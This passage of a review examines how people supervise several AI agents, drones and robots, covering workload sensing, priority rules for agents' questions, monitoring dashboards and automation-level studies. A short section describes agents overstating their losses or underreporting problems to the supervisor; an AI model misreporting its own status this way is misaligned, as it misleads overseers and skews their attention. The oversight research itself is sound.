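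Military helicopter pilots assessed 45 of the system's interventions in detail. They found 87% useful and judged the type of help appropriate in 93% of cases, but clearly understood it in only 78%. In 11% of cases they thought it took away too much work, and in 14% too little. These ratings are encouraging, but there was no comparison flight without the system, and the ratings don't cover moments when it should have stepped in but didn't.

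The task-based approach avoids part of the base-rate problem. The system can detect that the landing gear is still up shortly before touchdown without inferring anyone's mental state, and Brand and Schulte report that it extended the gear at the last moment in such cases. Its workload estimates are less certain because demand values are assigned to tasks, so a tired beginner and a rested expert get the same values for the same task. Someone also has to write and maintain the task model, which is feasible for a helicopter crew with standard procedures but much harder for a developer whose coding agents do something different every day.

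### Treating the supervisor's state as hidden

One alarm should change a system's estimate of the supervisor's state but rarely settle it. A *partially observable Markov decision process* works on this principle. It is a mathematical model for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. Chanel, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Automated Agents Teaming*, review several such models from their laboratory in Toulouse. One, for a robot that searches for a target, has these parts:

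- States: the robot's mode (autonomous or manual), the stage of the mission, and whether the operator is mentally available. The system can observe the first two directly, but not her availability, which the designers define as the opposite of attentional tunnelling.
- Observations: the output of a classifier that detects tunnelling from eye movements and heart signals.
- Actions: go to the search zone, search, handle the target, return to base, get the operator's attention, or launch a countermeasure, which is meant to break her fixation on one task.
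- Transition probabilities: how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.
- Reward: a number for each combination of state and action. The system seeks the highest expected total, with later rewards counting for less.

The system keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every action and observation:

new belief in *s*′ ∝ *P*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σₛ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × old belief in *s*

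Here *a* is the action, *o* the observation, *s* the old state and *s*′ the new one. The symbol ∝ means the system rescales the results to add up to 1. The sum predicts the new state before the observation arrives, and the first factor corrects the prediction. In the target-search model, the designers took that factor from the classifier's known error rates, so the system allows for the classifier's mistakes.

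With the detector from the base-rate example, one alarm raises the belief that the supervisor is overloaded from 10% to 39%. If an overloaded supervisor has an 80% chance of still being overloaded at the next check, and one who is not overloaded has a 2% chance of becoming so, the belief falls to 32% before the next observation. A second alarm then raises it to 73%, while no alarm lowers it to 8%. Depending on the rewards, the system can respond mildly at 39% and more strongly at 73%.

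How well these models work depends on those probabilities and rewards, which the designers of early models often guessed. In a search-and-rescue experiment by Gateau and others, the system used gaze to estimate whether a person, who also had to memorise digits, was free to identify targets for the robots. People did better on the digits when the system used gaze, and the robots' mission didn't suffer. But the designers invented the figures for how accurately people and robots identify targets. They also left the digit task out of the reward, so the improvement on it was incidental. The target-search model had run only in simulation.

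The laboratory later replaced such guesses with data from more than a thousand plays of an online firefighting game. In laboratory sessions of the same game, eye, heart, mouse and keyboard data together predicted whether someone would do well with a balanced accuracy of 74%, the average of the accuracies for high and low scorers. If overload were present 10% of the time, a detector with similar accuracy (74% sensitivity and a 26% false-alarm rate) would be right in only 24% of its alarms. The sessions also suggested that more automation helped low scorers but hindered high scorers, so the right action may depend on the person even when her current state is clear.

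### Does timing help by physiology work?

The yoked design recommended for performance triggers is also a good test of physiological triggers. Prinzel and colleagues used it with 36 people, who kept a moving circle on a target with a joystick while counting high-pitched tones. For 12 of them, the software gave them manual control of the joystick task when their EEG index fell below their own baseline and automated the task when the index rose above it. Another 12 each got the same sequence of switches as someone in the first group, and the last 12 got a random sequence. The group whose own EEG controlled the switches had significantly lower tracking errors and NASA-TLX scores than either of the other groups.

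This is the best evidence here that timing matters, because the yoked group had just as many switches. But no group worked at a fixed level, so badly timed switches may have harmed two groups more than well-timed ones helped the third. Steering one circle also differs greatly from supervising four drones, where a change to one agent can disrupt the plan for the rest.

Aygun and colleagues tested their pupil measurements with pairs of people who worked with two robots in a simulated space station. The people marked rock formations on a map and helped repair damaged power tubes. A person had to switch each damaged tube off before a robot fixed it and back on afterwards. Normally the robots patrolled and announced only which wing had a damaged tube. When either person's workload counted as high, a robot that found a damaged tube said which one it was, waited beside it and reminded them. While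 waiting, the robot couldn't discover other damage.

| Average per ten-minute trial | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Tubes repaired | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Tubes broken for good | 12.2 | 9.2 |
| Final health of the station | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| Correct marks on the map | 16.6 | 20.2 |

All the differences except the last were significant. But the robots spent 80% of their time in adaptive mode, so the experiment mostly compares helpful robots with less helpful ones. Aygun and colleagues argue that permanent help would have been worse because people would not have heard about damage elsewhere. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and they don't report measuring whether workload fell.

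The threshold may explain why the help was on so often. A single reading is rarely more than two standard deviations above the mean, but the software used the highest reading in 30 seconds. If a 30-second window contained ten independent readings, each with a 2.3% chance of exceeding the threshold, one person would trigger help 21% of the time and at least one of two people 37% of the time, even if the work were no harder than in practice. The trials became steadily busier, which would have raised these percentages further.

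In *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams*, Jo, Wang and colleagues (2023) divided tasks between people based on their estimated workload. Sixteen pairs watched camera views from six robots and clicked on abnormal objects, gaining a point for each correct click and losing three for each wrong one. A controller decided how many views each person got, estimating workload from sensors (an EEG headset, a wristband and a webcam), people's own ratings, or both.

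The controller is another hidden-state model. It assumes that performance peaks at a medium workload and that an extra view raises workload. In training, it received a reward of 0.33 whenever its model predicted that a new division would improve the team's performance, and nothing otherwise. The reward was therefore the same for a tiny predicted gain as for a large one, and errors in the performance model would have trained the controller to choose the wrong divisions.

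In half of the arrangements, people had to approve changes or, where the controller was off, could agree on the division beforehand. The scores below are relative to each team's own average:

| Basis for dividing the views | Without approval | With approval or discussion |
|---|---|---|
| No measurement | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| People's own ratings | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Sensors | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Both | 1.03 | 1.04 |

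Two-person teams that talked about the division beforehand did about as well as those with the full system. Without approval, teams scored about 404 points with sensors and 372 with a fixed division, a gain of 8.5%. The differences between arrangements were significant only at the 0.10 level, which Jo and colleagues chose because the study was exploratory, and workload ratings did not differ significantly. They expect a larger study to give a clearer result because the *p*-value fell as they included more teams. It might, but a falling *p*-value in one small sample is a poor basis for that prediction.

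### Other people, other days, real workplaces

Chanel and colleagues warn that these signals depend on the person, the task and the session. A threshold that suits a supervisor one day may be wrong for her after a bad night, or wrong for her colleague. Aygun and colleagues calibrated their equipment before every trial but still excluded three pairs because the software never detected high workload in the adaptive trial. They lost eight more to technical problems, which left 13 of 24. Excluding those three pairs makes sense for studying what the robots' help does, but someone choosing a system also needs to know how often the help never switched on.

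A headset controls the light that reaches the eyes, but in a control room the light varies with windows, lamps and screens that change from a dark map to a bright photograph. Emotion is harder to correct for than light. If a distressing picture made a supervisor's heart race, a system might take over her tasks even though she was coping well.

Overload is also much more common in experiments than on the job. In the SAHRTA pilot, three of the seven blocks were designed to overload people. If people were overloaded 43% of the time, 81% of the alarms from the detector in the base-rate example would be correct, compared with 39% in a job where overload takes up a tenth of the shift. An employer who relied on the laboratory figure would greatly overestimate how often the same detector's alarms would be correct at work.

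A detector is also hard to check in the workplace, because nobody sets the true workload there. A sensible first step would be to run it for a few weeks without letting it change anything, and compare its alarms with missed alerts, unanswered questions and brief ratings from the supervisors. If the number of unopened pictures predicts trouble at least as well, there is little reason to have supervisors wear sensors.

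### Objections to monitoring workers' bodies

A heart sensor used to measure workload may also reveal illness or a sleepless night, and an eye tracker records everything the supervisor looks at on the screen. An employer could use the same records to decide whom to promote or dismiss. Supervisors may agree to wear sensors only because refusing would look bad.

A common reply is that high stakes can justify monitoring a supervisor's mental state. If an overloaded supervisor may miss a family on a roof, that family has an interest in her state too. The employer can also limit what the system keeps. The software could compute a single estimate of her state on her own computer, delete the raw signals after 30 seconds and use the estimate only to offer help. She could switch it off without giving a reason, and managers would never see individual results.

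These safeguards answer much of the objection about records, but less of the one about pressure. They also don't fully work in a team, because if the software moves two drones from one supervisor to her colleague, both can guess why. Some of Jo's participants said they felt sorry when they scored lower than their teammates. Most participants still preferred a changing workload to a fixed one, but they were volunteers in an experiment of about 90 minutes, with no job at risk.

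Asking people how busy they are is less intrusive than using sensors, but Jo and colleagues point out that someone could exaggerate to get less work. Sensors are harder to fool, which benefits employers but is part of what workers object to. The incentive to exaggerate depends largely on how the system uses the answers. People have less reason to mislead a system that only postpones minor questions than one that passes their work to a colleague.

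The case for sensors also depends on how much they add to less personal information. A record of waiting questions and neglected tasks contains no physiological data, but it is still surveillance, and Brand and Schulte's system tracks the pilots' eyes to find out what they are doing. On present evidence, an employer should try such records and a conversation about how to divide the work before asking anyone to wear an EEG headset. Sensors are easier to justify where a missed overload could kill someone and a trial at that workplace has shown that they detect cases the simpler methods miss.

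## Directing the supervisor's attention between agents

Even a perfect measurement of a supervisor's workload would not show which agent she should look at next. Suppose that, within a minute, one drone over a flooded valley photographs what may be a person on a roof, another stops at a power line, and a third reports a weak camera signal. All three need her attention, but she can look at only one at a time.

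Each switch also takes time, because she has to recall what the next drone was doing and what she last told it. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues lost track across several coding sessions and "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot".

### A simple priority rule

The supervisor can give each waiting agent a priority and start with the highest:

priority = expected loss per minute of delay / minutes of handling time

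The loss is an expected value, so a blurred shape that is probably a water tank counts for less than a clear picture of a person. Handling time runs from the moment she turns to the agent until it can continue. With made-up values, the three drones compare as follows:

| Problem | Loss per minute of delay | Handling time | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible person on a roof | 6 | 4 min | 1.5 |
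| Power line | 3 | 1 min | 3 |
| Weak camera signal | 2 | 2 min | 1 |

She should deal with the power line, then the roof, then the camera. The drones get their answers after 1, 5 and 7 minutes, so the total loss is 3 × 1 + 6 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 47. Ranking by loss per minute alone would put the roof first and raise the total to 53. Ranking by handling time alone would put the camera before the roof and raise the total to 51.

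The rule works because swapping two neighbours in the queue reduces the total loss whenever the one in front has the lower priority. For example, handling the power line before the roof makes the roof wait one extra minute, for a loss of 6, while the reverse order makes the power line wait four extra minutes, for a loss of 12.

This is Smith's rule in scheduling theory. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, note that it gives the best order for AI agents' questions when the agents have no other work and every answer takes equally long.

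Delay can do little harm even when a decision is important. A coding agent that has paused before deleting a database may lose almost nothing by waiting, so its question can come last, although it deserves a careful answer. The rule also depends on losses growing steadily. If the drone with the weak camera will run out of battery and fall into the water unless she responds within four minutes, an answer after seven minutes is useless. Dealing with the drone before the roof raises the calculated loss only from 47 to 51, so a display should show deadlines as well as priorities.

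### How switching changes the order

If the supervisor needs three minutes to recover the context whenever she turns to another drone, the handling times become 7 minutes for the roof, 4 for the power line and 5 for the camera, and the priorities fall to 0.86, 0.75 and 0.4. The roof now comes first, because a quick question loses much of its advantage when recalling the background takes longer than answering.

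Switching time also affects whether an alert should interrupt her. Suppose she has two minutes of work left on the roof picture when a new problem appears that loses 5 a minute and takes one minute to fix. If switching took no time, she should interrupt her work, because that would delay the roof by one minute, for a loss of 6, while finishing the roof first would delay the new problem by two minutes, for a loss of 10. But if each switch takes a minute, interrupting delays the roof by three minutes, for a loss of 18. Finishing the roof first still loses only 10, so she should do that.

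In practice, switching time depends on what the supervisor was doing before. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (2022) studies a physical version of this, in which a supervisor has to travel to robots that have failed, so each robot's handling time changes whenever the supervisor moves. It compares several rules for choosing the next robot, including going to the closest. Similarly, a supervisor who has just studied one street in the valley can answer a second question about it quickly, so it often makes sense to group related questions even if their priorities differ.

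### Why one score per agent is not always enough

An agent with an open question may still have useful work to do. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one coding agent building a daily sales report asks which time zone defines a business day, and another building a checkout page asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Either agent might be able to write other parts of its code while it waits, or find the answer in old records and withdraw the question.

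Wang and colleagues model several such agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time. They prove that no ranking that scores each agent separately is always optimal. A small example, simpler than their model, shows why. Suppose each answer takes one minute:

- The report agent has two minutes of other work, and each minute of delay after that loses 5.
- The checkout agent has stopped, and each minute of delay loses 1.

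The person should answer the checkout agent first, because the report agent will still get its answer by the time it needs it. Suppose a third agent asks a question, and its situation is identical to the report agent's. If the checkout agent still goes first, one of the other two waits a minute too long, for an extra loss of 5. If the checkout agent goes last, it waits two more minutes, for an extra loss of only 2. The checkout agent should now come after the report agent, although nothing about either has changed.

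Their solution estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other by needing the same person. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its total penalty was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% lower than with three standard rules for when to ask. But the software was given each search's likelihood of success and the penalty for each delay in advance. The simulated person always answered correctly, and took no longer to answer when the previous question was about something else. The small gap is good evidence that the method solves the mathematical problem well, but little evidence of how well it would suit a tired developer.

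A separate score for each agent can still be good enough. In simulations of robots that needed occasional help, *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (2021) found that such a score led to lower penalties than three other rules, and that the rule that only reacted to problems did worst. A score is also easier for a supervisor to understand and overrule than a calculation about every pair of agents.

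### When agents misreport their own problems

The priority rule needs figures for loss and handling time, which the agents often supply. If every drone overstated its loss by the same factor, the order would not change. But if only the drone with the weak camera overstates its loss, reporting 8 a minute instead of 2, its priority rises from 1 to 4 and it goes to the front of the queue. The true total loss then rises from 47 to 55, which is worse than if the supervisor had ignored the losses and done the quickest jobs first.

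Wrong estimates of handling time cause similar problems. If the drone above the roof predicts that its picture will take one minute instead of four, the supervisor handles it first and the total is 53. These estimates are easier to correct than estimates of the loss from a delay, because the software can record how long each kind of problem takes. Records rarely contain the loss, since nobody knows what would have happened with a faster answer.

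The worst case is an agent that has a problem but doesn't report it, such as a drone with mud on its camera. It never joins the queue, so no sorting rule can bring it to the supervisor's attention.

### Advice on what to do next

Software can also estimate what will happen if the supervisor takes an action, instead of relying on the agents' figures. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) lists ways to help an operator who can't keep up with a large fleet, including agents that filter the robots' requests. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) built an agent that recommends actions to a person in charge of six simulated search drones.

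When a drone's image software detected a possible missing person with high confidence, the drone stopped and waited for the operator to check. At lower confidence, the drone looked more closely and sent an alert that expired after a while. The operator also had to handle malfunctions, read messages with new information, and set the height, speed and confidence thresholds for each kind of area.

The advising agent displayed the three actions with the best predicted effect on the rest of the mission. To train it, the researchers recorded people working without advice and generated about 1,000 variations on these missions, in which the operator might, for example, change a threshold halfway through. The simulation used each person's average speed and accuracy, so the predictions allowed for human delays and mistakes.

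With the advice, people found 20% more targets and the drones covered 26.2% more of the search area. The coverage result is convincing (*p* = 0.002), but the target result is weaker. Its *p*-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from directing attention. Operators changed the search settings 6.75 times on average with the advice and 2.25 times without it. The drones may have covered more ground because they flew with better settings, regardless of which alerts the operator looked at first.

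Participants estimated that they could manage an average of 7.54 drones with the advice and 6.83 without it. The study did not test these estimates, because every mission had six drones. Measuring capacity would require varying the fleet size to find where performance stops improving, as Crandall and Cummings did. The estimates may partly reflect how much participants liked the advice. Average NASA-TLX workload scores did not differ significantly (57.52 with the advice and 58.94 without it), so they give no clear sign of spare capacity for a seventh drone.

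Operators can miss advice that is meant to help them sort alerts. In an early version of Barr and colleagues' system, the drones' alerts and the agent's advice had separate tabs. Operators felt under pressure to answer the drones and often missed important advice. The researchers then put both in one list, distinguished by colour.

### Signals at the edge of the screen

A coloured signal takes less time to read than a list of recommendations, and it can stay in view while the supervisor works on something else. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a signal with a computer-use agent, which operates ordinary programs by clicking and typing.

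Sidekick shows a small window with a one-sentence summary, a picture of the agent's screen and a coloured status. After each action, a second AI model compares the screen before and after to judge whether the action worked. The window starts green and turns yellow after more than three consecutive errors, orange after more than six and red after more than eight. At red, Sidekick pauses the agent. When the user returns to the agent's window, she gets a spoken or written summary and a replay of what the agent did, and the agent stays paused until the replay ends.

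Thirty people did arithmetic problems while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers made the agent enter two wrong scores in each column of 16. A correct entry earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 12, while each arithmetic answer gained or lost 1 point. People worked in eight-minute sessions with Sidekick, with an ordinary chat window, or with a chat window plus a small text display whose colour never changed.

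| Average per session | Chat | Text display | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet score | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Spreadsheet errors | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Total score | 148.3 | 138.9 | 162.6 |
| NASA-TLX | 53.0 | 56.5 | 54.1 |

People did significantly better on the spreadsheet with Sidekick than with either the text display or chat. Their total scores with Sidekick were significantly higher than with the text display, but not significantly higher than with chat (*p* = 0.079). Arithmetic scores and workload did not differ significantly among the three. The averages suggest that people scored roughly five points lower on arithmetic with Sidekick than with chat, so Sidekick may have distracted them a little.

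The spreadsheet gain depends heavily on the scoring. Correcting an error was worth 15 points, so the 1.2 fewer errors with Sidekick account for 18 points of its 19.5-point advantage over chat. If a wrong entry had lost people only 3 points and they had behaved the same way, the advantage would have been about 9 points. A tool like this is most useful when an agent regularly makes errors with serious consequences.

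Most participants praised the colours, but these probably do not explain the whole improvement. The two deliberate errors in a column could not by themselves turn the window yellow, which takes four errors in a row. The summary and replay may have done more to help people find wrong scores. Chang and colleagues tested all the features together, so they could not separate their effects.

A count of consecutive errors is good at detecting a stuck agent but much worse at detecting one that often goes wrong. An agent that repeatedly failed three times and then succeeded once would fail 75% of the time, yet its indicator would stay green. One participant's comment that the text display's unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine" suggests that this could be harmful.

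Sidekick also covers only one agent. With four agents, a supervisor who saw two red windows would know that both agents had stopped, but not which delay mattered more. The automatic pause limits the damage while she is away, but adds another agent to the queue.

### Knowing where to look without knowing what to do

Long and colleagues built a dashboard that covers several coding agents at once. The developers they interviewed reacted mainly when a session finished, asked for clarification, hit an error or took unexpectedly long. To notice these events, the developers watched for a spinning icon to stop or clicked through their windows. Seven of the 14 developers also kept written notes so they could resume a session later.

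The dashboard replaces much of this with a card for each session. A card turns yellow and blinks when the agent needs input, and the developer can open the session directly from the card. A star marks any session that must finish before another task can start. This is a sensible addition to the priority rule, because delaying such a session also delays the work that comes after it.

In the trial with 16 developers, who completed 63% more tasks a minute with the dashboard, the largest improvements were in awareness:

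| Rating from 1 to 7 | Without dashboard | With dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed when agents finished or needed them | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Switching sessions disrupted their focus | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The last two differences were not significant. With only 16 people, the trial could have missed a modest improvement in control, but any such improvement was clearly much smaller than the one in awareness. A yellow card shows a developer that an agent is stuck, but to help, she has to find out from the code what the agent has tried and why it failed. Nine participants saw no difference in how easy the agents' work was to check, four found it easier with the dashboard and three found it easier without.

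Planning may also have contributed more to the faster work than attention did. Before the agents started, the system identified tasks that would change the same file and suggested doing them one after the other. Developers who reported the greatest gains in coordination tended to gain the most in measured output, whereas better monitoring was correlated with feeling more efficient. These correlations are only exploratory, but they are a reason not to attribute the whole 63% to the coloured cards.

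The evidence for reduced burden comes from people's own ratings, and 20 minutes gives a developer little time to forget why she started a session. Recovering the context might be harder over a full working day with interruptions, which could make the dashboard more useful or less adequate.

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard for agents that may run for hours or days. It shows each agent at a desk in a cartoon office. The user can open a feed of an agent's actions, a timeline of how long each activity took, its files or a detailed technical log. The user can also interrupt the agent with a message, rewrite its task or give the job to a more powerful model.

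Eight people used AgentGUI and an existing dashboard to answer questions about recordings of agents' work. With AgentGUI, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93% right instead of 80%. They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration. One person's score of 50% lowered the average for the existing dashboard, though the other seven averaged only about 84% with it.

The questions came with guidance on where to find the information, so the study measured how easily people could understand an agent once they knew where to look, but not whether they would have chosen the right agent. Participants also didn't have to redirect a live agent, which Zhao and colleagues name as an important next test.

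AgentGUI can also check an idle agent before the user does. An automated manager divides the task into criteria, looks for evidence that each is met in the agent's record and files, and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. In a test with small models that had to produce 15 files, one such check raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% for one model and from 92% to 98% for the largest. Some files were missing because the agent had tried to save them in a place the system did not allow. The test checked only whether the files existed, so it does not show whether the manager would notice a file with the wrong contents. Zhao and colleagues also report no comparison with simply telling the agent to check its own work.

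### What summaries leave out

Any display for several agents has to omit most of what they do. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* recommends summarising an agent's goals, current state, recent actions and pending decisions. This summary covers what a supervisor needs to answer a question, but it can omit an old decision that has turned out to be wrong.

Suppose the agent building the sales report uses the server's time zone without asking. Forty steps later, the summary lists the daily totals as complete and all tests as passing. Both statements are true, but sales made late in the evening may count towards the wrong day. The supervisor would need to know that the agent made a choice and what the alternatives were. A useful summary would therefore include the assumptions the agent made without asking, however long ago, and anything it could not check.

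A second model that writes the summary may have no record of which of the agent's choices were assumptions, and it can make mistakes of its own. Long and colleagues' system partly addresses this by keeping three versions of each session's history: a short summary, a longer account of changes and decisions, and the complete record. A developer can start with the short summary, but she has a reason to check the other two only when something seems odd.

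Summaries can also make supervisors less suspicious, because people learn from the effort of keeping track. Some participants said they normally refreshed their memory of each session by checking on it, and did this less when the dashboard did it for them. One described this as "giving up my internal representation". Another became less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work deeply. So a tool that reduces switching time may also leave the supervisor less prepared to step in.

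Long and colleagues suggest setting the amount of detail separately for each task. A change to a database's structure deserves a closer look than a corrected typo. This is sensible, but someone has to recognise in advance which tasks need the closer look, and a task that seemed minor can turn out to matter.

A supervisor can also set aside time to check agents that have not asked for help. Suppose 20 jobs are finished and two contain errors that their summaries omit. If she picks four jobs at random and checks them thoroughly, she has about a 37% chance of picking at least one faulty job. If she only works through the queue of help requests, she will find neither, because an agent that reports a finished job does not ask for help.

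## Whether the supervisor's workload falls

Developers ran more sessions at once with Long and colleagues' dashboard, so easier supervision did not necessarily reduce their total work. A claim that a design "reduces workload" can mean less work per agent, less total work, the same work in another form, or the same load with more agents.

### How savings disappear

Suppose a supervisor has three drones over the flooded valley. Each needs her help four times an hour, for 3 minutes each time, so the drones take up 36 minutes of every hour. A better display then halves the time she needs for each request. Three things could happen next:

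| Outcome | Drones | Helping drones | Checking the display's suggestions | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new display | 3 | 36 min | 0 min | 36 min |
| Less total work | 3 | 18 min | 0 min | 18 min |
| Same work in another form | 3 | 18 min | 18 min | 36 min |
| Same load with more agents | 6 | 36 min | 0 min | 36 min |

Helping a drone takes half as long in all three cases, but the supervisor gains spare time in only one of them. With six drones she may be worse off, because she answers 24 requests an hour instead of 12. If she needs half a minute per request to recall the drone's situation, her total work rises from 42 minutes an hour to 48.

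Workload ratings fell in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment with two vehicles and hardly changed when Barr and colleagues' advising agent helped people with six drones. Like most experiments, these two fixed the number of agents, so they do not show what would happen if an employer responded to the help by assigning more vehicles.

### What more automation does on average

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. The degree rises when automation does more within a stage of the work, or when it extends to a later stage, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the meta-analysis's main result in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The result is that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails.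 They call this the lumberjack effect, because higher trees fall harder.

For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the result always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
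| Performance when people took over after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 |

The evidence on workload is the weakest of the four. Ratings fell with more automation in six experiments, rose sharply in two and showed no relationship in four. The published *p*-value is 0.056, but the test statistic beside it (−1.284, from 12 experiments) corresponds to a one-sided *p*-value of about 0.11. The ranking method also treats all significant differences alike, regardless of size, so the average doesn't show how much workload changed.

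The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In these, the correlation was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after a failure. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and both were by researchers who also wrote the meta-analysis. Keeping people involved in choosing actions is still sensible if they may have to take over, but the evidence for it is weaker than a correlation of −0.90 suggests.

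### Do the results apply to professionals?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubt that results from students doing laboratory tasks apply to complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Those four give the trade-off little support. More automation helped airline pilots, made no difference to air traffic controllers on any measure, and had no effect on military personnel in one drone experiment. In another drone experiment, it made performance worse.

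Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the trade-off with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they report that situation awareness rose with more automation instead of falling, and that the expected changes in workload and in performance after a failure did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues object that the study did not properly test the lumberjack effect, which concerns failures of the automation itself, such as planning software that sends a drone into a power line. In the study, the automation helped crews carry out procedures and kept working while a valve in the plant failed. The equivalent in the valley would be a drone with a broken motor, which good planning software might well help the supervisor deal with. They also object that the study tested situation awareness by asking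 crews which readings were important, not what the readings were, and that it did not measure performance in normal operation. The crews' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

The objection about the valve is convincing, so it is still unclear what would happen to professionals when their software fails. But the objection gives little support to the claim that automation reduces workload. Wickens and colleagues reasonably suggest that a study with eight crews in each condition may have been too small to detect some differences. Still, the average effect in laboratory studies was already weak, so a designer who promises a lighter workload should measure workload on the job.

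In partially automated driving, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no significant difference in mental workload between partially automated and manual driving. But drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when the automation was on.

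The driver has much less to do with her hands, but the average workload does not clearly change. Supervising may take up some of the effort that steering used to require, and other activities may take up more. Some studies found lower workload, but one found higher workload, which its researchers attributed to supervising the car for a long time. The average change could therefore be near zero because workload falls for some drivers or on some roads and rises for others.

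### Help that depends on where the supervisor has been

*Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) reports an experiment in which a change detection aid made work easier after an interruption and possibly harder without one. The experiment concerned software that keeps a ship or oil platform in position by controlling its thrusters. The operator has little to do until something fails, and then may have to take over quickly.

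Twenty-two students watched nine readings, such as wind strength and thruster power, in 12 scenarios of about five minutes. In half of the scenarios, they spent roughly the last two minutes on an unrelated attention test. An alarm then sounded, and they had to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the vessel. In half of the scenarios, arrows marked any reading that had recently risen or fallen significantly. The arrows stayed on the screen, so students could still see them after the attention test.

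| Situation | Correct responses | Time for a correct response | Effort, from 0 to 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption, no arrows | 80% | 14.6 s | 49.6 |
| No interruption, arrows | 70% | 14.8 s | 52.7 |
| Interruption, no arrows | 58% | 26.4 s | 78.6 |
| Interruption, arrows | 78% | 23.9 s | 67.3 |

After an interruption, the arrows significantly improved accuracy and reduced effort. Interrupted people were still much slower than those who had watched throughout. The arrows showed what had changed, but people also had to remember what they had been doing.

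Without an interruption, the arrows brought no benefit. Van der Kleij and colleagues conclude that the arrows increased workload, and participants complained that the arrows distracted them and gave them more to read. But effort rose by only about 3 points, and the researchers report no separate test of that increase. The drop in accuracy was not significant. In their conclusions, they also write that the higher workload occurred among interrupted participants, which contradicts the figures in their results.

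If both differences are real, the aid saves about 11 points of effort after an interruption and adds 3 without one. It would then reduce average effort if interruptions affected more than about 22% of scenarios. A supervisor with four drones is away from each one most of the time, so she would probably benefit. The arrows might work better still if they appeared only when she returned to a drone she hadn't looked at for a minute or two. The software could detect this from which drone's view she has open, without measuring her mental state.

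### Faster work is not always lighter work

Lim, Choi and Yang (2019), in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, tried to reduce the workload of people in charge of six drones. The drones produced 170 short tasks in ten minutes. For each task, the operator looked for a target in a photograph and clicked one of two buttons before the drone left the area.

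The adaptive version of the control station added four features to the ordinary one. It displayed the time left for each task, turned a bar on the map red when 5 seconds or less remained, and changed the colour of the drone's control panel in the same way. It also recommended which drone to handle first, based on the time left, where the operator was looking and how long that person usually took. Thirty people used both versions:

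| Average | Ordinary station | Adaptive station |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 3.20 s | 2.93 s |
| Tasks completed | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| Pupil diameter | 4.32 mm | 4.18 mm |
| Calculated fan-out | 3.01 | 3.26 |

All five differences were significant. If the times cover only the handling of each task, people spent about 499 seconds of the ten minutes on tasks instead of 544, so they were still busy 83% of the time.

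It is much less clear whether the work felt lighter, because the study had no workload questionnaire. Lim and colleagues take the narrower pupils as a sign of lower workload, but pupils respond mainly to light, and the adaptive station changed the colours of its screens. The other eye measurements don't support the conclusion. The researchers expected slower eye movements and more blinking with the adaptive station, but the eyes moved significantly faster and, if anything, blinked less. Perhaps people were working harder to keep up with the extra signals.

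Practice may also explain part of the performance gains. The ordinary station comes first in the description of the procedure, but according to the results section the order was random. If everyone used the ordinary station first, some of the 8% reduction in time per task could come from having already done 170 tasks.

The higher fan-out doesn't mean that each person could supervise more drones, because Lim and colleagues calculated it by dividing the time available for the tasks by the time people took. It therefore rose almost automatically when people worked faster. The ordinary station had a fan-out of about three by this measure, yet people using it completed 95% of the tasks from six drones.

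### Too little to do

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Watching for rare failures is tiring, and people cannot keep it up for long. Skills such as steering a process by hand also fade without practice. The operator is therefore out of practice when she has to take over, even though the process is behaving abnormally and requires more skill than usual.

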